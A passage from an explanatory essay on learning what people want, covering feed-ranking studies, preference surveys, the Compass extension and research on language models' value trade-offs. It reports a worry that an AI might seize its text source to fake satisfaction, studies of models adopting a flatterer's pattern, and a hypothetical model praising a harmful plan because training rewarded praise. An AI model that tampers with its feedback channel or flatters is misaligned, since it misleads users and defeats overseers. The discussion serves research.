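Ranking by people's answers has problems too. Milli and colleagues took the roughly 20 tweets each person had rated and selected the ten that person most wanted. These contained less anger and hostility overall, but hostility fell mainly because there were fewer attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before, and the reader saw fewer tweets from opponents. There may have been few civil tweets from opponents to choose from, since each person rated only about 20 tweets, many of them originally chosen for engagement. Still, someone may want a fair picture of politics in general but not want the individual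 tweets that would provide it.

Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, asked 20 young American adults to think about such conflicts. The participants said they wanted high-quality news but engaged with low-quality posts. When they designed a feed for an imagined person, they balanced accuracy and diversity against entertainment and considered the person's relationships. They rated the results as more satisfying than a feed built for engagement. Kim and colleagues chose only people who showed a gap between what they said and did, so the study examines how people explain the gap and can't show how common it is.

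### Which questions a platform chooses to ask

Platforms have begun to use surveys as well as clicks. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes asking a random sample of viewers how well a video matched their interests. When Meta's older rules of thumb classed a video as a match, viewers agreed 48.3% of the time. A model trained on the survey answers raised this to 63.2%. In a test with over 10 million users, feeds that gave some weight to the new model received 5.4% more high ratings, and total engagement rose by 5.2%.

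So a somewhat better model of people's interests can suit both the users and the company. What suits the company might still differ from what suits users, depending on how the company decides which survey question is best. *Retentive Relevance* (Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) compared three survey questions on a large social media platform, with about 60,000 to 76,000 answers to each from 18 countries. The authors, who all work at Meta, tested whether each question helped predict if a user would return the next day.

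| Survey answer added to the prediction | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| None | 78.0% |
| Whether the video was worth the user's time | 78.0% |
| How well it matched the user's interests | 78.2% |
| How likely the user was to return for more posts like it | 83.0% |

The answers to the last question shared little information with likes, watch time and other engagement signals, so asking people provided information that their behaviour did not. When the researchers used predicted answers to adjust the ranking for 14 days, complaints that a post was "not interesting" fell by 2.6 percentage points.

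But they had selected the question for how well it predicted return visits. Asking whether a video was worth someone's time seems closer to asking what is good for them, but the answers were useless for predicting return visits. A person can come back every day to something she considers a waste of time. Bakhshi and colleagues acknowledge that their results cover only the short term and don't establish any long-term value to users.

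### Letting people describe their wishes

Clicks and five-point scales let people explain little about what they want. *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026) tested feeds based on interviews about what people wanted to see. Participants preferred the interview-based feed in 48% of comparisons and an ordinary baseline in 29%, and had no preference in 23%. A feed that people set up through a structured manual process showed no statistically significant improvement over the baseline.

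People also change their minds or forget what they asked for. Barua, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Compass*, built a browser extension for YouTube Shorts that prompts people about their preferences while they watch. Someone who watches several video game clips and then dislikes one might get a suggestion to avoid video games. If someone has asked for scientific fun facts and a clip about human culture comes up, the extension may ask whether that counts. This gives people a simple way to act on their meta-preferences by saying which of their habits the feed should ignore.

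YouTube's recommender learns from behaviour, so Compass simulates viewing and clicks that match what the user says she wants. It also adds and removes videos directly.

In a ten-day trial with 15 people, one group used Compass and the other used a version in which they had to take the initiative. Compass users refined their preferences 11.5 times on average, compared with 0.14 times in the other group. Videos they wanted made up 49.3% of Compass users' feeds, compared with 20.3% in the other group. This is partly because Compass puts such videos in the feed, but Compass users also spent 58.7% of their viewing time on wanted videos, compared with 21.0% in the other group.

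The trial is very small. Both groups could express their wishes in the same terms, and they differed mainly in how often the software asked and whether it acted on the answers without a reminder. For these users, much of the improvement seems to have come from keeping a simple model up to date.

### Asking a language model what the human wants

A language model is trained on far more human descriptions of what people want than any survey contains. At the end of *The Artificial Intentional Stance* (2019), Steiner raised the idea of using these descriptions by asking GPT-2 what the human wants.

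There is also an argument that predicting text well requires some model of its writers. Andreas (2022) points out in *Language Models as Agent Models* that language models are trained only on documents, with no direct evidence of what was in the writers' minds. But each writer was trying to achieve something, and Andreas argues that a model can infer properties of the writer from the text so far and use them to predict the next word. If a letter begins by complaining about a late delivery of strawberries, a request for a refund is more likely to follow than a recipe. Centaur and the ordinary language model it was built from both succeed at predicting choices in psychology experiments, which fits this argument.

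Steiner later sketched a way to connect such knowledge to action. An AI would learn one internal representation for both text and sensory experience, and so could translate between a scene and its description. Designers would then give it a phrase like "human values satisfied", and it would choose actions that made the world match that phrase. He hoped that language would keep the AI's concepts close to human ones. An AI could otherwise learn a superficial version of human values, just as an image classifier might learn to recognise dogs by the texture of their fur and then fail on a bald dog.

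Rohin Shah, summarising the scheme, liked its general spirit and expected ordinary research to give AI systems common sense eventually. He thought the hard part would be getting a system to use its common sense when interpreting instructions. He was less worried that it would take an instruction to extremes, because understanding what people mean includes understanding that they don't want that. But he noted that the scheme had no protection against Goodhart's law. An AI searching for the situation that best matches "human values satisfied" may find one that exploits a flaw in its understanding of the phrase.

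Another reader worried that the AI would take control of its source of text and fill it with statements that everyone was happy. Steiner agreed this was a serious problem, but he hoped that an AI that had learned how language normally corresponds to the world would describe the result more accurately, as a swarm of machines guarding a text channel. He also thought the scheme could learn that "Charlie wants to go to the gym" without learning how Charlie wants others to model him.

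### Honesty and kindness about a bad cake

Researchers can use models from psychology to examine how language models weigh competing human values. Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, used a model of polite speech that other researchers had developed for people. In one scenario, someone who has baked a cake asks what the speaker thought of it. The speaker privately rates it from one to five stars, then chooses one of eight replies.

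In the psychological model, the speaker cares about conveying the truth, making the listener feel good, and appearing to balance the two in a certain way. The model gives each of these a weight, adds them up, and uses the Boltzmann formula to predict the reply. The table gives an example for a one-star cake, with invented numbers and without the concern for appearances. The truth score is the logarithm of the probability that the listener will correctly infer one star, and the kindness score is the number of stars she will infer on average. The truth and kindness scores are −0.2 and 1.2 for "terrible", −0.9 and 2.4 for "not amazing", and −5 and 4.8 for "amazing".

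| Weight on truth and kindness | "Terrible" | "Not amazing" | "Amazing" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.08 | −0.24 | −3.04 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.75 | −0.10 |
| 0.2 and 0.8 | 0.92 | 1.74 | 2.84 |

A speaker who cares equally about honesty and kindness is most likely to say "not amazing", and people who are trying to be both do tend to use indirect phrases like this. Murthy and colleagues used a language model's replies to infer how much weight it gives to each. This is inverse reinforcement learning applied to a language model instead of a person, and the result depends on the assumed planner in the same way.

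The researchers tested models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI that were current in early 2025. Telling a model to be informative or to make someone feel good shifted the weight it gave to different goals in the expected direction, and more sharply than the same instructions shift people's. In *Using Cognitive Models to Reveal Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, Murthy and Qian (2025), two members of the team, say they expected a flatterer to put a lot of weight on appearances and try to appear kind, but give little weight to truth or the listener's feelings. All three companies' models showed this pattern when told to make someone feel good rather than give informative feedback. The change was sharpest when the models had a small budget for reasoning before they answered.

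The team also tracked smaller models through training on human or synthetic feedback. The weights changed most in the first quarter of this training. The starting model seemed to matter more than the set of feedback, so a chatbot may already have some of its values before anyone rates its answers.

The weights predicted held-out replies with about half the error of random weights. This result is useful but leaves room for other explanations, and choosing from eight phrases is much simpler than holding a conversation. The researchers found the flatterer's pattern in models they had asked to please people, so they still need to test whether the method can detect unrequested flattery.

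The experiment separates knowing what people want from acting on it. The instruction to make someone feel good gave the models no new information about cakes, stars or hurt feelings. They used the same information about the listener for a different purpose. An update to a chatbot's reward signals can have a similar effect. A language model may be able to explain that the woman would rather hear about the mould before she gives up her job, and still praise her plan because its training rewarded praise. To correct this, its developers would have to reward it for acting on the explanation, which would again require someone's judgement of what she wants.
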